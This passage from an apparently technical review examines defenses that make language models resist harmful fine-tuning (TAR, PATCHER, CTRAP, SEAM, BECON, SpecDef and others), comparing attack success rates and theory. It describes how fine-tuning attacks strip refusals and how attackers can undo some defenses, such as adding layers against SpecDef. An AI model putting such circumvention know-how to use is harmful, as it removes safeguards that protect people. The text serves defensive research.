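Other measurements fit the depth account but can't confirm it. Rosati and colleagues compared the weights of each defended model, layer by layer, with those of a successfully attacked one. The differences were concentrated in the last layers for adversarial loss but spread fairly evenly for RepNoise. The team acknowledges that the meaning of such changes is uncertain. They also measured the probability of harmful answers at each layer. Adversarial loss lowered it mainly near the end of the network, while RepNoise lowered it throughout. But RepNoise's ascent term trains every layer to lower this probability,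 so the result mostly confirms that the training worked.

### Do the probes show that information is gone?

The most direct evidence for removal comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The team ran 15,000 BeaverTails question-and-answer pairs through each model, averaged the activations at each layer, and trained a probe to tell the harmful pairs from the safe ones. Lower accuracy on a defended model presumably means that its activations contain less information about harmfulness. The probe was significantly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the original model or the one with adversarial loss (*p* < 5 × 10⁻¹²). Attacking the RepNoise model didn't restore the probe's accuracy.

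However, the probed model was an earlier version with β = 4, not the β = 0.001 model that resisted the attacks. Rosati and colleagues repeated the test on the main model and found that average probe accuracy was only 0.003 below the original's, a difference that is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.065). The β = 4 model had lost measurable information but was still easy to attack, scoring 0.65 after the strongest attack, compared with 0.12 for the main model.

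The probe also detects only whether a text is harmful, which a model needs to know in order to refuse, but the defender wants to remove the model's ability to write harmful answers. A model could lose that ability and still recognize harmful answers, or keep it even though a simple probe fails. Harmful training made the undefended model far more harmful without raising probe accuracy. Lower probe accuracy is therefore neither necessary for resistance nor good evidence that harmful information was removed.

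Removing information in the strict mathematical sense may not be possible. A language model computes its activations deterministically. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that for many such networks, when the inputs are discrete, as words are, the mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*) between inputs and activations is a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved something similar for standard transformer language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Two different prompts almost surely produce different activations, and ordinary gradient training preserves this. They ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding two prompts that produced the same activations, and built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the activations.

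The proof covers training on the usual prediction loss, and nobody seems to have extended it to RepNoise's objective. If it does carry over, the activations of a RepNoise model still identify the harmful text, so they contain everything the text reveals about the answer, and RepNoise can only make that information harder to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for reconstructing prompts, where the activations determine the input and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

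One control in the main experiment also suggests that missing information doesn't fully explain the model's resistance. The team attacked a copy of the network with random weights, which contains no knowledge. It scored 0.46 to 0.49 after 1,000 harmful examples and 0.82 to 0.86 after 10,000, while the RepNoise model never scored above 0.13. If RepNoise worked only by erasing knowledge, its model should have learned at least as fast as the random network. Rosati and colleagues don't consider the control useful, because a random network only learns to mimic the harmful text. But the RepNoise model was trained on the same text and didn't learn to mimic it, so its weights probably also obstruct harmful training.

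## What do longer simulated attacks and built-in collapse add?

Booster simulates only one attack step, and one way to address the limits of this is to simulate a longer attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) does this with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method designed for models whose weights anyone can download. The TAR models that withstood an attack also had poor general knowledge afterward. Later methods cause that kind of collapse on purpose.

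### Rehearsing a whole attack

TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, which doesn't itself have to survive fine-tuning. Each update then has four steps:

1. Pick an attacker, which here means a fine-tuning recipe with its own dataset and learning rate.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model with that recipe for 64 steps.
3. Measure how unsafe the copy is at several points along the way, and compute the gradients that would make it safer.
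4. Add those gradients to one that preserves ordinary abilities, apply the sum to the original weights, and throw the copy away.

The objective is

minimize over *w*: λ₁ × average over attackers of *R*(attack(*w*)) + λ₂ × *K*(*w*)

where attack(*w*) is the weights after the simulated attack and *R* is a loss that is low when the attacked model is still safe. *K* is the prediction error on ordinary text, plus a penalty for moving the model's representations of that text away from where they started. Step 4 relies on the same shortcut as Booster. It treats the attack as a fixed displacement, so that a gradient computed at the attacked weights can update the original ones.

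TAR also differs from Booster in its objective, which depends only on the model the attacker ends up with, not on how far the harmful loss has fallen. This brings back the problem of a loss without an upper limit, which Booster's first version also had. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when they simply trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and stayed low afterwards.

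They replaced that goal with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next word pieces. Entropy does have a maximum, about 11.76 for Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 pieces, reached when every piece is equally likely. With this loss, the attacker made little progress at any of the 64 steps. For refusal training they used a different *R*, which rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

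Training with longer simulated attacks helped. Versions trained with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps were each then attacked for 1,000 steps. The longer the simulated attacks, the longer the attacker's loss stayed high.

### Twenty-six attackers

The main test concerned dangerous knowledge instead of refusals. The team tried to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from correctly answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. For biosecurity, they attacked each model with 26 fine-tuning recipes, running each recipe three times for 500 steps. The recipes varied in optimizer, learning rate, batch size, data and number of trained weights. RMU and LLMU are earlier methods for making a model unlearn a subject.

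| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) before attack | Biosecurity questions before attack | Biosecurity questions after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

TAR did similarly well on chemical and cybersecurity questions, averaging 27.1 and 28.6 after attack. This resistance comes from the simulated attacks, since the initial safeguard alone scored 27.3 before attack and 61.6 after. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects.

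An average is a lenient way to score a defense, because a real attacker needs only one recipe that works. If 22 of the 26 attacks had left the biosecurity score at 28.1 and four had restored it completely to 70.5, the average would be 34.6, almost exactly TAR's average. Tamirisa and colleagues say that scores stayed near chance for nearly all attacks, so the failures are probably concentrated in a few recipes. They name LoRA-style attacks and learning rates unlike those in training as weak spots.

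The 26 attackers also used a limited range of data. Twenty used a biology dataset that TAR had trained against, and two used only harmless data. Only two used hazardous biology text that the defender had never seen, as the generalization condition requires.

TAR's resistance also depended on which attacks were simulated during its training. An earlier version failed against attackers who mixed a phase of harmless training with a phase of harmful training, which brought the biosecurity score back to 58.7. After the team added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulated ones, the score fell to 29.7, and the average over all 26 attackers fell from 44.9 to 35.2. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, though developers can only patch those they find before release.

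The team corrected two problems after the paper's first version. The data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a lot of hazardous material, which left the model open to clever prompts, so the team retrained it on clean data. A software bug had also given the test attacks their examples in orders already used in TAR's training. With the bug fixed, the defense still held for 500 steps, but between 500 and 1,000 steps the result varied with the order of the data.

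TAR's results are much weaker for refusals, which most immunization research is about. After five fine-tuning attacks using a set of 541 harmful conversations, jailbreak prompts succeeded against TAR's model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3 model. Before any fine-tuning, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against TAR's model and 14.7% against the ordinary one. TAR's model also scored 6.3 out of ten on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model. A provider using TAR would therefore release a considerably less safe and lower-quality model in order to reduce jailbreak success after an attack by less than nine percentage points.

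### Reusing one long attack

TAR simulates a new attack for every update, so a rehearsal of 300 steps would need almost five times as much attack computation as one of 64. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper way, called PATCHER. The computer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and subtracts the original weights from the result. The difference, δ, is the attack vector. It then runs 1,000 ordinary alignment steps with the loss

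½ × alignment loss(*w* + δ) + ½ × alignment loss(*w*)

so the model learns to give safe answers both as it is and with the whole attack added to its weights. After that it computes a new δ, and it goes through this cycle 15 times. That makes 4,500 harmful steps in total, compared with 48,000 for TAR's biosecurity model. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment's weight shifts have a fixed length, but PATCHER's are as long as the simulated attack makes them.

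The paper gives a theoretical argument for both choices. It compares the gradient that PATCHER uses with the exact gradient of the alignment loss after a real attack of *T*test steps, when the simulated attack has only *T*train steps. The relative error is at most

η × [ *M*₋ × *T*test + *M*₊ × *G* × (*T*test − *T*train) ] + smaller terms

Here η is the learning rate, *M*₋ and *M*₊ bound how sharply the harmful and alignment losses curve, and *G* bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the alignment gradient. A longer rehearsal shrinks the second term. Reusing δ for *k* steps adds only η² × *M*₋ × *M*₊ × *T* × *k*, where *T* is the length of the attack, which is small when η is small.

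Lengthening the rehearsal does not shrink the first term, because that term comes from the shortcut of treating the attack as a fixed displacement. The argument also assumes that the real attacker uses the defender's data and learning rate, so it supports longer rehearsals only against attacks that share both.

The experiments fit the two predictions reasonably well. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps improved the defense a lot, and lengthening it further helped less. Reusing δ for 500 steps instead of 200 made little difference, but at 1,000 steps, the setting in the main experiments, the success rate on AdvBench (a set of harmful requests) rose from 11.0% to 18.2%.

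The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and an attack that updated all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. A language model, Qwen3-Max, graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the percentages for harmful requests from three collections:

| Alignment method | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
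|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 48.5 | 71.7 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

Vaccine and Booster did worse than no immunization, even though the PATCHER team searched for good settings for both. Both methods' designers had tested them mainly against LoRA. TAR's result may be partly due to the setup, since its simulated attackers trained on four examples per step here, compared with 64 in its designers' recipe.

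The size of PATCHER's lead over ordinary alignment depends heavily on which model does the grading. Averaged over the three collections, Qwen3-Max gives ordinary alignment a score of 51.1 and PATCHER 20.9, a reduction of nearly 60%. When four other language models graded the same comparison, the reduction was between 22% and 27%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave scores of 21.6 and 16.9. PATCHER came first under every judge, and Vaccine and Booster stayed behind ordinary alignment, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gain.

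PATCHER's benefit was limited in some tests. When the attacker raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005, the overall attack success rate was 64.4% with PATCHER and 79.9% with ordinary alignment. Llama3-8B trained with PATCHER still answered 56.4% of the AdvBench requests after the default attack. LoRA attacks at the low learning rate rarely succeeded even against ordinary alignment, averaging 1.3%, compared with 0.4% for Booster and 0.7% for PATCHER. A provider that fine-tunes with LoRA at a low learning rate therefore has much less to gain from PATCHER than a developer who publishes the weights.

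### Making harmful training ruin the model

The other approach lets harmful training proceed but makes it destroy the model's general abilities. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CTRAP* that removing harmful knowledge can't work for long, because a capable model can quickly learn it again. They fine-tuned two defended Llama-2-7B models, one using RepNoise, on 500 harmful examples. The defenses helped at first, but after about 400 steps the models were roughly as harmful as an undefended one.

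CTRAP, short for Collapse Trap, uses a simulated harmful step much like Booster's:

minimize over *w*: alignment loss(*w*) + λ × *C*(*w* − α × ∇*h*(*w*))

where ∇*h*(*w*) is again the harmful gradient and *C* is the collapse loss, the model's error at predicting one fixed word, "error", at every position in ordinary conversations. If the model gives that word a probability of 1%, *C* is 4.6, and at 90% it is 0.1. Minimizing *C* at the shifted weights produces a model that works normally but starts repeating "error" once it moves in the harmful direction. After a harmful attack, a CTRAP model that received a question about curse words began its answer with "There are no" and then wrote "error" over and over.

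The main experiments used LoRA and files of up to 500 examples, with 20 passes through the data. In the harsher setting every example was harmful. For Gemma2-9B the harmful scores were:

| Harmful examples | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 7.1 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 65.5 |
| Booster | 4.0 | 16.4 | 47.1 | 60.8 | 66.9 |
| RepNoise | 10.0 | 21.2 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 62.6 |
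| CTRAP | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 11.3 |

Another table in the paper swaps the averages for Booster and RepNoise, so the labels on these two rows may be reversed. Neither method helped much with 500 examples. Across purely harmful files, CTRAP averaged 10.4 on Llama2-7B and 1.5 on Qwen2-7B, compared with 34.2 and 22.4 for ordinary alignment.

The rise from 2.5 to 11.3 is a little worrying. If the collapse deepened as harmful training went on, as Yi and colleagues describe, a longer attack should leave the model less able to write harmful answers. The longest run was 1,000 steps, so it isn't clear whether the score would level off or keep climbing. CTRAP also shares Booster's weakness of simulating only one attack step.

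The evidence that collapse causes the low scores is also somewhat confused. Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises sharply during harmful training and take this as a sign that collapse has been triggered. By their own definition the loss should fall, because a collapsed model predicts "error" very well. Perhaps the curve shows the model's loss on normal text. The "error" answer is better evidence, but it is only one example.

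### Setting the gradients against each other

CTRAP specifies what the broken model should do. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026) instead introduces SEAM, a method meant to make any progress on harmful data reduce the model's performance on benign data. SEAM goes further than Henderson and colleagues' "self-destructing" models because harmful training is supposed to make the model worse at everything.

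Let *g*ₐ be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and *g*_b the gradient on benign data. SEAM minimizes

unlearning loss + α × refusal loss + β × cos(*g*ₐ, *g*_b)

The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Pushing it towards −1 means that a gradient step that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign loss. For example, if both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8, a harmful fine-tuning step of length 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the benign loss by about 0.08.

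The unlearning loss raises the model's error on harmful answers layer by layer, as RepNoise does. It is meant to make the attacker take more steps, so that the damage has time to build up. The refusal loss trains the model to decline the same harmful prompts and keeps the unlearning from damaging the model. To avoid computing the Hessian, SEAM compares gradients at points a tiny distance apart, as Zhao and colleagues did.

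Wang and colleagues trained Llama2-7B with SEAM for 500 steps, using 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 general instructions. Before any attack, the model had barely changed. It averaged 50.8 on four general benchmarks, compared with 51.6 for the original, and both had a harmfulness score of 5.0. Customers could still fine-tune the SEAM model, which then scored 94.4 on SST2 (94.0 for the original), 89.7 on AGNEWS (90.0), 17.3 on GSM8K (18.8) and 43.7 on AlpacaEval (40.4).

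They then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, at learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.0002. They report a "no-win situation" for the attacker, in which weak attacks leave the model safe and strong ones leave it unable to write sensibly. This holds only if no attack is strong enough to remove the refusals but gentle enough to preserve the model's abilities. Later evaluators have searched for such an attack, using a wider range of attacks than the designers did.

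SDD, or Self-Degraded Defense, is a 2025 method with a simpler recipe. It trains the model to answer harmful prompts with good answers to something else, so a request for help with fraud might get a helpful paragraph about gardening. The objective is ordinary SFT:

minimize over *w*: average of −log *p*(good unrelated answer | harmful prompt)

Unlike CTRAP and SEAM, SDD needs no harmful answers. Wang and colleagues describe its aim as making high-quality answers less likely during harmful fine-tuning. An attacker who trains the model to give harmful answers to harmful prompts must lower the probability of the good ones, and the hope is that this also weakens the model's ability to write good answers. But the objective doesn't simulate an attack or include a term that links these prompts to the rest of the model's behaviour. Whether the damage spreads depends on how much the model's processing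 of the two overlaps, which SDD doesn't control directly.

### The customer with a few bad examples

In the open-weight setting, collapse mostly hurts the person who caused it. Tamirisa and colleagues make this point about TAR and consider the attacker responsible for preserving the model's abilities. They also warn that benign users must keep hazardous material out of their data or risk getting a model that performs poorly.

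In a hosted service, that warning applies to a larger group. Huang and colleagues think most harmful uploads are accidental, and a customer whose file contains a few bad examples may pay for a model that no longer works. Some customers need harmful text, such as a company training a model to recognize abusive messages, and it's unclear whether a trap could distinguish their training from an attack.

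The best evidence on small amounts of harmful data comes from CTRAP. Yi and colleagues mixed harmful examples into files of 500 SST2 sentences and measured these harmful scores on Gemma2-9B:

| Harmful share | Ordinary alignment | Booster | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 22.3 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 28.4 | 19.4 | 3.3 |

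When 5% of the file is harmful, or 25 examples, CTRAP's advantage over Booster is half a point. Averaged over all five harmful shares, Booster was slightly ahead on Llama2-7B, scoring 3.1 to CTRAP's 3.6 (lower is better). The collapse trap helps mainly when much of the file is harmful, which is when the provider has less reason to worry about the customer.

The main results don't include accuracy on SST2 after fine-tuning on a mixed file, which is the number this customer would want. After fine-tuning on clean files, CTRAP's average accuracy was within a point of ordinary alignment on all three tasks. Yi and colleagues say that a mixed file also activates the trap, but more gradually than purely harmful data. So some customers with contaminated files probably receive a damaged model, but we don't know how damaged it is.

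SEAM's geometry suggests that the damage might come late in training. Suppose the cosine between the benign and harmful gradients is again −0.8, and 10% of the customer's file is harmful. While the two gradients are equally long, the benign examples dominate, and training lowers the benign loss and raises the harmful one. But the benign gradient shrinks as the model learns the customer's task. Once it's less than about 9% as long as the harmful gradient, further training makes the model worse at the task. This is a first-order estimate with invented numbers, and a customer's task won't have exactly the gradient SEAM trained on. If it's roughly right, though, the same file could produce a good model after a few epochs and a ruined one after many.

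PATCHER doesn't have this problem, because it trains the model to stay both safe and useful after an attack. In the default test, where a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the model still solved about 30% of the mathematics problems. The team reports that this accuracy was comparable to that of a model with ordinary alignment.

Collapse has one advantage for a provider. A collapsed model fails the accuracy check that an unsafe one can pass, so the provider could withhold it and ask the customer to clean the file, but only if the collapse is severe enough to notice. The provider would probably deliver a model that lost three points of accuracy, and the customer could not tell why it was worse.

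## Is removing harmful information safer than obstructing its relearning?

Removing harmful information is the safer goal when an attacker holds the model's weights. If a method really erased what the model needs to write harmful answers, the attacker would have to put it back, which takes data as well as training. If a method only obstructs relearning, the information is still in the model, and the attacker just needs to get around the obstruction. But no method applied to an already trained model has convincingly removed such information, and a good obstruction may be enough in a fine-tuning service, where the provider controls the training.

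### What each method tries to change

RepNoise is the main immunization method designed to remove harmful information, although the probes gave little sign that it succeeds. Unlearning methods such as RMU have the same goal. Booster and TAR leave the harmful knowledge in place and obstruct training on it. CTRAP also leaves it in place and relies on a collapse trap, while SEAM combines removal and obstruction by adding an unlearning term to a similar trap.

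Vaccine, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment and PATCHER fit neither description, because nothing in their objectives acts directly on the harmful answers.

A method can affect a model in ways it wasn't designed to. RepNoise was designed to remove harmful information, but the comparison with a random network suggests that it works partly by obstructing relearning.

### Which evidence would tell them apart?

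To judge removal, we need to know how a model without the information would behave. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two standards. Untraining should produce a model like one retrained without certain examples. That model may still predict those examples correctly, because it learned the same pattern from others. Unlearning a concept should produce a model that does no better than one that never saw any example of it. Retraining a model without the BeaverTails answers would meet the standard for untraining but would probably change its behavior very little, since a large text collection contains plenty of similar material.

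The nearest thing to a model that never learned a subject is one whose developers filtered the subject out of its pretraining data, as *Deep Ignorance* did with hazardous biology. In their 2026 study of convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues trained this model and several defended ones on biology text until they passed 60% on the WMDP biosecurity questions:

| Model | Score before attack | Steps to pass 60% at learning rate 0.00001 | Steps at 0.00003 |
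|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 48.2 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8 | not reached in 510 | 126 |

RMU and RepNoise lowered the starting score, but models treated with them relearned the subject almost as fast as the undefended model. A model that had lost the knowledge should take much longer. The filtered model did, even though it started closer to the target. However, it has a different base from the other four, and the unfiltered version of that base also learns very little at learning rates below 0.00001, so some of the delay may come from the base model rather than the filtering.

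Removal and strong obstruction both slow relearning, so slow relearning can't show which one occurred. A sharper test trains the model on some of the erased facts and then asks about others that can't be inferred from them. If the model recovers those other facts, it must have kept them, because the training data didn't contain them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) applied this test to gradient ascent, RMU and training on incorrect facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, whenever unlearning had left its other abilities intact. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on separate, harmless data can bring back forgotten content, which that data can't have supplied.

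A probe that finds the information proves that the model still contains it, but a probe that finds nothing, as with RepNoise, is much weaker evidence that the information is gone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) explains why a probe can find information in a model that passes every test of its outputs. The model's final stage, which turns activations into words, can become insensitive to a fact, so that almost none of it reaches the output. This change doesn't affect the earlier layers, which determine how much of the fact the activations contain.

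A longer attack also helps to distinguish removal from obstruction. Once an attacker gets past an obstruction, all the model's old abilities in that area should return at once, whereas after removal the attacker should get back only what the training data teaches and what the model can work out from it. Most immunization papers report a harmful score on unseen prompts, which mixes recovered abilities with generalization. A model with good general abilities can generalize from a few hundred harmful answers whether or not it remembers any others.

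### Why training slows in a narrow valley

Obstruction has the better-developed theory. It treats the attack as an optimization problem and works out what makes gradient descent slow.

Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. A model has a different curvature in each direction, and the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, contains all of them. Its largest and smallest singular values, σ_max and σ_min, are the curvatures in the steepest-sided and the flattest direction. (This reading assumes that the loss curves upward everywhere, like a bowl.) The condition number is their ratio:

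κ = σ_max / σ_min

At κ = 1 the bowl is perfectly round. At a large κ it is a long, narrow valley.

Suppose the harmful loss depends on two weights and equals 50*x*² + ½*y*². The curvature is 100 in the *x* direction and 1 in the *y* direction, so κ = 100. Gradient descent uses one learning rate for both. Training diverges at any rate above 0.02. At 0.03, for example, each step multiplies *x* by −2. At 0.01, *x* reaches 0 in one step, but *y* shrinks by only 1% a step and needs about 230 steps to fall tenfold. The steep direction limits the learning rate, which makes progress in the flat direction slow.

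The general result, which Zheng and colleagues use as the basis for immunization, is

‖*w*ₜ − *w*\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^*t* × ‖*w*₀ − *w*\*‖²

where *w*₀ is the starting point, *w*ₜ the weights after *t* steps and *w*\* the weights with the lowest loss. To find how many steps guarantee a tenfold reduction in the squared distance, set (1 − 1/κ)^*t* = 0.1. At κ = 10 this gives 0.9^*t* = 0.1, or about 22 steps. At κ = 1,000 it gives 0.999^*t* = 0.1, or about 2,300 steps. A hundredfold increase in κ makes the guaranteed time about a hundred times longer.

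### Narrowing the valley for harmful data only

A defender who raised κ for every task would slow fine-tuning for every customer. Zheng and colleagues therefore define an immunized model as one that makes κ much larger on the harmful task than it would be without the model, does not increase κ on the harmless task, and performs competitively on the harmless task. They analyze a simple case in which the released part of the model is a matrix θ that transforms the input data, and the attacker trains only a linear classifier on top. The attacker's Hessian is then θᵀ*K*θ, where the matrix *K* describes how the harmful data varies in each direction. The Hessian for the harmless task has the same form with its own *K*, so the defender looks for a θ that raises κ on the harmful data without raising it on the harmless data.

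The method adds two penalties to ordinary training, one that raises κ for the harmful data and one that lowers it for the harmless data. On a house-price dataset, it made the harmful κ about 19 times larger and the harmless κ about 19 times smaller. Using only the penalty on harmful data raised the harmful κ 90-fold, but it also raised the harmless κ 72-fold, which would obstruct harmless fine-tuning too.

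Selective obstruction is impossible if the two datasets vary in the same directions and in the same proportions, because every θ then gives them the same κ. Zheng and colleagues say that matching directions alone are enough to rule it out, but a small example suggests otherwise. Suppose the harmless data have variances of 100 and 1 in two directions, and the harmful data have variances of 2 and 1 in the same directions. Stretching the second direction tenfold multiplies its variance by 100, which lowers the harmless κ from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful κ from 2 to 50.

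The theory covers linear models, and the experiments extend only to image classifiers. In those experiments, the method raised the harmful κ relative to the harmless one by factors of about 3 to 41. ResNet18 lost three to six points of accuracy on its original task, while a newer type of network gained slightly. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted the method to Llama-2-7B, the harmful score after an attack mixed with SST2 data was 38.6, higher than the 36.3 for ordinary alignment. They were testing it as a competitor to their own method, but the result suggests that it doesn't carry over easily to language models.

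### Why a narrow valley isn't enough

Nguyen and colleagues, whose group also developed Antibody, object to the argument itself. The formula is an upper bound on the distance that remains after *t* steps, so it limits how slow gradient descent can be, but a defender needs a limit on how fast it can be. A large κ is necessary for slow training but not sufficient.

The two-weight valley shows the difference. If the attacker starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, the harmful loss is 50.5. One step at a learning rate of 0.01 takes *x* to the bottom and lowers the loss to 0.49. Although the condition number is 100, this step removes 99% of the loss because the starting point was high on the steep wall, where the gradient is large. The weights are still far from the minimum, but an attacker who wants harmful answers doesn't need to reach it.

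Nguyen and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound. Measuring the harmful loss from its minimum, it has roughly the form

loss after *t* steps ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3*t*) × starting loss − weighted sum of squared gradient lengths along the way

A defender can raise this bound by increasing κ and by making the harmful gradients shorter. If the gradients are long, the subtraction makes the bound negative, and a negative bound guarantees nothing. The proof assumes positive curvature everywhere, a learning rate below 2/σ_max, and gradient descent on the full dataset at every step. An attack on a language model doesn't have to satisfy any of these conditions. The sum also includes every point the attacker passes through, but immunization can only flatten the region around the released weights.

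Their method, BECON, adds three terms to the alignment loss:

alignment loss + λ₁ × plateau loss + λ₂ × smallest squared gradient − λ₃ × largest squared gradient

The plateau loss is Booster's penalty with more weight on the examples whose loss changes most in the simulated step. If one example's loss fell by 0.1 and another's by 0.3, Booster would penalize the average, 0.2. With a weighting temperature of 0.1, BECON gives the second example 88% of the weight and penalizes about 0.28. The penalty therefore stays high when the model would learn some harmful examples quickly, even if it would learn others slowly.

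The other two terms raise κ without computing the Hessian. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into smaller groups and computes a gradient for each. Up to a constant, the squared length of the longest gradient is a lower bound on an estimate of σ_max, and the squared length of the shortest is an upper bound on an estimate of σ_min. To raise κ, training lengthens the longest gradient and shortens the shortest, which takes two extra backward passes.

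These terms partly work against each other, since one rewards a large harmful gradient and the plateau loss penalizes it. The combination can still work if the large gradient stays confined to a few directions. In Nguyen and colleagues' ablations, both parts helped, though by amounts that varied widely across tasks. They checked the curvature directly on only one small matrix in a model with 0.6 billion weights, where σ_max rose and σ_min fell as intended.

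Flattening the harmful loss raises the same worry as it did with Booster, that the flat place might be one where the model has already learned the harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues reply with an inequality:

gradient length² / 2σ_max ≤ harmful loss above its minimum ≤ gradient length² / 2σ_min

A small gradient proves that the model's harmful loss is near its minimum only if σ_min isn't small. With a gradient of length 1, the loss can be at most 0.5 above the minimum if σ_min = 1, but as much as 50 above if σ_min = 0.01. So BECON's flat region could be far from the harmful minimum, but the inequality doesn't show that it is. The BECON paper also reports a harmful score of 0.67 before any attack, compared with 0.81 for ordinary alignment. That shows that the model refuses, but it doesn't establish how well the model predicts harmful answers, because the Booster model also refused while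 its harmful loss was low.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning and doesn't prevent it.

### How cheaply can an attacker undo the slowdown?

Rosati and colleagues tried to build the strongest possible version of this defense, then proved a limit on it. Their method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a huge factor and inserts a layer after each matrix to cancel the change. The model's outputs stay the same, but the curvature of the loss becomes enormous. An attacker's learning rate is then either too small to change anything or large enough to make training diverge. SpecDef needs no training and took under 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights. With a factor of 10,000, relearning WMDP biology broke Llama-3.1-8B at all five learning rates they tried. The method would also break harmless fine-tuning, because it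 raises curvature for every kind of data.

Two theorems establish the limit. The first assumes that the input data is bounded and that the activation functions and their first two derivatives don't amplify their inputs much. Under these assumptions, any change that can raise the curvature arbitrarily while leaving the outputs the same must act through the weight matrices.

The second bounds how much larger an attacker has to make the model to undo it. If *M* is the largest singular value among the model's *n* weight matrices, an attacker can reduce it to *M*^(1/*k*) by adding at most (*k* − 1) × *n* linear layers, which makes the model roughly *k* times larger. If the defender has raised *M* to a million, a model three times the size brings it down to 100. If the defender squares *M* to a trillion, the attacker needs a model six times the size to do the same. The defender can raise *M* with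 almost no effort, but the model size the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of *M*.

In practice, the overhead was a little higher. On a model with 360 million weights and SpecDef applied to every layer, undoing a factor of 100,000 took about four times as many parameters, and undoing ten million took about ten times as many. Rosati and colleagues attribute this to moderately large singular values in many layers multiplying together. For the largest factor, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases would deter a casual user but not a well-funded one.

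Rosati and colleagues claim that the limit applies to any open-weight method that works by slowing harmful training. The theorems alone don't show this, since Booster, TAR and BECON change the model's outputs and don't raise curvature without limit. The wider claim depends on an argument against the alternatives. A defender could trap the attacker in a bad local minimum, but these are rare in large networks, and random noise in training can move the model out of them. The defender could start the model further from the harmful solution, but a pretrained model is already close to the solutions of most tasks. The defender could also flatten the loss, as Booster and BECON's plateau term do, but the attacker can then use a higher learning rate. The argument is plausible and supported by the team's attacks on earlier defenses, but it isn't a proof. They allow that a more selective kind of flattening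 might give some resistance.

An attacker can get around convergence-rate control by adding layers or raising the learning rate. A customer who only uploads a file can do neither, so this limit hardly matters when the provider controls the pipeline. Rosati and colleagues make a related distinction between safety, which aims to prevent accidents, and security against a determined attacker, and they rule out convergence-rate control only as a route to security.

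### Blocking the gradient instead of slowing it

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to stop harmful examples from changing the model at all. (This Huang did not design Vaccine and Booster.) Their setting lies between a hosted service and a full release. Users can train most of the weights, but the provider keeps a small component fixed and protected, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations.

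The component sits after the model's last layer and multiplies the hidden representation *h* of each word piece by the number *s* = *hWh*ᵀ. The provider calculates the fixed matrix *W* from its own harmful examples so that *hW* is zero for them. Every term of the gradient with respect to *h* contains a factor of *hW*, so no gradient from these examples reaches the layers below.

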